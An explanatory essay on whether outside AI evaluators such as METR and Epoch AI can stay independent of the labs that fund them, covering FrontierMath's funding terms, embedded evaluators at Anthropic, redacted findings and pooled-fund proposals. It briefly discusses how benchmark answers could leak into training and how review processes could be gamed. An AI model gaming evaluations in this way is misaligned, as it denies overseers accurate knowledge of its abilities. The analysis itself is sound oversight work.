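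The advice to applicants was also more precise than in 2024. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggested at least 1,000 items for simple tests and at least 100 for complex tests with long conversations. It asked developers to check AI graders against human experts and to measure both harmful answers and needless refusals.

The comparison with 2024 is not entirely fair, because a test of how a chatbot treats a distressed user contains no weapons secrets and is much easier to publish. But a total budget and a deadline would have been no more sensitive in 2024 than in 2026. The wellbeing page still named no grantees in November 2026, which is unsurprising because applicants did not learn until 5 October whether they could submit a full proposal.

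## Can an evaluator be independent of the laboratory that pays it?

### Five ways to influence outside work

A laboratory can influence outside work by paying for it, choosing what it measures, advising the people who do it, and controlling their access to models and what they publish. How much each of these matters depends on whether the outsiders are building a test or judging a model or company.

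An evaluator that depends on one laboratory's fees has a reason to avoid findings that might lose it the next contract. Test developers face some of this pressure too. Under Anthropic's initiative, a developer had to finish a pilot before learning whether the company might buy the test, so it had a reason to build something Anthropic would like. Outsiders can't repeat a judgement based on confidential documents, but if a finished test is public, other researchers can read the questions, check the answers and run it on any model, so they have a good chance of noticing a bias towards Claude.

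Publishing a test lets critics find its flaws, but it does much less to correct the choice of what to measure. Anthropic chose which subjects to fund, and critics can't examine tests that nobody wrote. The scope of a review creates the same problem when a company hires an evaluator. If the company asks about only one risk, it may get an honest opinion on that risk and none on the others.

Anthropic also offered developers advice from its own specialists. This probably makes tests better, since the company knows how to get the best performance from its models. But it gives the company some say in how its own models are tested. If a test is public, outsiders can look for signs of that influence. It is harder to tell whether a company's comments on a draft softened an evaluator's conclusions.

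Access can mean as little as sending questions to a model, or as much as inspecting its weights and training records. The 2024 announcement did not promise test developers any special access. Those who build public tests can often manage without it, but evaluators usually can't. When the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release, it did not have the final version and had not done its own fine-tuning. Judging the model's dangerous abilities reliably would have required both, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

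Control over publication matters more for evaluators than for test developers, because an evaluator who has seen confidential evidence needs the company's permission to share it. Anthropic did not specify whether test developers could publish Claude's scores, but once a test is public, anyone can run it on a released model and publish the result.

These protections disappear if a laboratory buys a test and keeps it secret. Outsiders then have to trust the developer almost as much as they would an evaluator.

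### The objections of 2024

When Anthropic announced the initiative, SiliconANGLE warned that any AI company setting up new benchmarks could profit from using them to show that its models are better than others. It also said that researchers might have to accept Anthropic's definitions of safety, because the company wanted tests that matched its own safety levels. The Stack wrote that it was unclear how Anthropic would share the results with the industry.

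The commercial objection applies most directly to tests of useful abilities, such as scientific reasoning, where a high score helps to sell Claude. A high score on a weapons test hurts business because it can lead to expensive safeguards and a delayed release. For those tests, the laboratory has an incentive to fund ones that its models will fail, or to set the danger threshold too high. Both are harder to notice than a company boasting about its scores.

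SiliconANGLE's concern about definitions is partly right. If one company pays for much of the work in a small field, its categories can become standard simply because tests exist for them. But nobody had to apply, and Anthropic had taken outside advice on its safety levels. The Stack's objection was also reasonable, since Anthropic had not settled who would own the finished tests.

The best argument for taking a laboratory's money is that there may be little other money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) strongly criticize evaluators' dependence on AI companies, but in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* they also describe philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. Laboratories also have technical knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. If the funding produces a test that others can rerun, the benefit to the public may outweigh the harm from the conflict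 of interest.

The shortage of evaluators came up again after Anthropic revised its RSP in October 2024. In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that no third party seemed able to do a strong audit of the company, and that Anthropic funded new evaluators to help the field grow. The employee did not name the initiative or any recipients. A critic replied that Anthropic could give METR better access before releasing models and let it publish its findings.

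Someone from METR then joined the discussion and agreed that METR was short of capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice. But they considered laboratories' willingness to share access and information "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise", especially for work that takes little of METR's time, such as reviewing a draft policy or placing an employee inside a laboratory to observe. METR has an interest in getting more access, but its account is more credible because it also admitted its own limits. If this account was right, funding new evaluators would not have been enough unless laboratories also gave them access.

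### FrontierMath

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong even when the outside organisation only builds a test. The research organisation Epoch AI developed the benchmark with mathematicians and announced it in November 2024, but did not mention OpenAI at first.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes OpenAI's role in the benchmark. Epoch AI approached several potential funders before OpenAI provided the money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

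Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain until January 2025 who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know the details. The contract does not excuse this, because it allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying.

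OpenAI had already published a FrontierMath score for o3 and said it had not used the data to guide the model's development. No public evidence contradicts this. But Epoch AI disclosed in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. One reader advised Epoch AI to get the promise in writing.

Epoch AI's remedy was the set of 50 problems whose solutions no AI developer could see. If a model did much better on the other 250 problems, that would suggest it had learned their answers. This is a good safeguard, but the set was unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score, and Epoch AI's project lead said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the set.

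Fifty problems are also too few to catch a small advantage. Suppose a model can solve 25% of the problems in both sets. Its score would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points on the 250 problems and 6.1 on the 50. The difference between the two scores would have a standard error of √(2.7² + 6.1²), or about 6.7 points, so a gap of up to about 13 points could be luck. OpenAI would also see the statements of the 50 problems, so it could work out the answers itself or train on similar problems.

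The terms of OpenAI's funding caused Epoch AI's trouble, because they gave OpenAI the answers to the test problems and let it decide when the public learned of its role. The money itself did not obviously make the problems easier or worse. Anthropic's 2024 announcement did not rule out similar terms. To avoid the same trouble, an evaluation developer would have needed the right to name its funder from the start and a set of questions that Anthropic could not see.

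### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether Anthropic was following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess models during training. Amodei compared them to supervisors who work inside banks.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, evaluators need expertise in assessing advanced models and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

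Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This arrangement is much closer to what METR asked for in 2024 than a grant to build tests would be.

METR has substantial funding from other sources. In August 2026, it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. AI companies it evaluates have also given it computing credits and non-public access, though not necessarily cash.

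METR's independence is more doubtful in other ways. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. As evidence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would usually have a conflict of interest in auditing it.

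The point about authority is the strongest. Bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR can publish criticism and can complain publicly if Anthropic ends the arrangement. That gives Anthropic some reason to cooperate, but METR can't force it to change anything. Even if METR never takes a fee, it depends on Anthropic for the access it needs to do the work.

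Accenture fits Anthropic's criteria much less well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An unfavourable report could therefore hurt both Accenture's relationship with a client and a product Accenture uses heavily. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better and said it was paying because neither was available yet.

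Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty had built some of the biology tests that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, so it has moved from developing tests to evaluating the company. SecureBio has made the same move. Their experience is useful, but so few organisations have the necessary skills that it may be hard to find an evaluator with no previous ties to the laboratory.

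### Findings without the evidence

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings under the October arrangement, but EconoTimes reports that it can require METR to remove information that falls into predefined sensitive categories. Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of them. The headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) said that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators, which is true of METR's conclusions but much less true of the evidence behind them.

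METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from using AI in its research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

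For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only information in the categories predefined in the October announcement. This does not show that Anthropic broke its promise, because the assessment may have had its own terms. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's access began on 12 August, two months before the announcement. The narrower rule might have made little difference anyway. In October, Anthropic gave information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and a study of how fast the company is improving its models depends heavily on such information.

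METR was entitled to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It used this right and published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than a report with undisclosed edits.

Readers still can't check the main result. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the benchmarks alone are compatible with almost no acceleration. METR also relied on evidence that the public can't see, and wrote that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than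 would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

Even so, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the acceleration below a factor of two, without showing how close it was. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

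METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February risk report did not adequately support its argument about the risks of automated research. It published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned changes, and explained the differences, so readers can see how contact with the company affected the review. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

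These disagreements are good evidence that METR does not simply approve what Anthropic writes, but weaker evidence that it would catch deliberate deception. After an earlier review of a sabotage risk report, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and its methods would not be robust against a company trying to game the process. Embedded staff can check more for themselves, but Brinsa reports that Anthropic could still refuse individual requests during the autumn assessment.

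Anthropic's safety policy provides for outside review of some heavily redacted risk reports. GovAI explains that this applies only to models above a very high level of capability, and only if Anthropic itself considers the redactions significant.

### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen as a warning. The accounting firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would also set standards for evaluators, rotate those who work with a single company, and give them a protected way to report interference.

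The proposal would make it much harder for a laboratory to punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract, but it leaves open whether the money would be enough. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million. The lower figure would pay for only about five laboratory trials like Active Site's. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, although that money is for building capacity as well as doing evaluations.

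A pooled fund also doesn't provide access. The AI Safety Fund, for example, was limited to models already released. An evaluator with secure funding but no access could not have done METR's autumn assessment. Koivula and Tlaie recognise this and ask for access rules as well, but a voluntary fund has little power over a company that refuses to follow the rules or stops contributing.

Philanthropy already works for some organisations. METR's $71 million is more than the most that Koivula and Tlaie suggest a large AI company should contribute. But donors can change their priorities, and an evaluator that depends on one foundation may be no more secure than one that depends on one laboratory. Donors also can't require a company to open its records.

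Government bodies don't need a laboratory's fees, and some have staff who can see classified information about weapons, so they are well suited to the tests that private evaluators find hardest. But they are not necessarily more open, as the secrecy of the US government's tests of Claude on nuclear topics shows. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose a form of government support by 15 December 2026. The proposal would cover who pays embedded evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

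Legally required audits could address the problem that funding alone can't solve, because a law can give evaluators access that the company can't withdraw. The law can also limit what the company may redact, or require it to show the full evidence to a regulator when publication would be dangerous. Koivula and Tlaie note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already identifies situations in which companies need independent assessments. But requiring an audit is not enough if the company can still choose and pay its auditor, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen for its mandatory audits.
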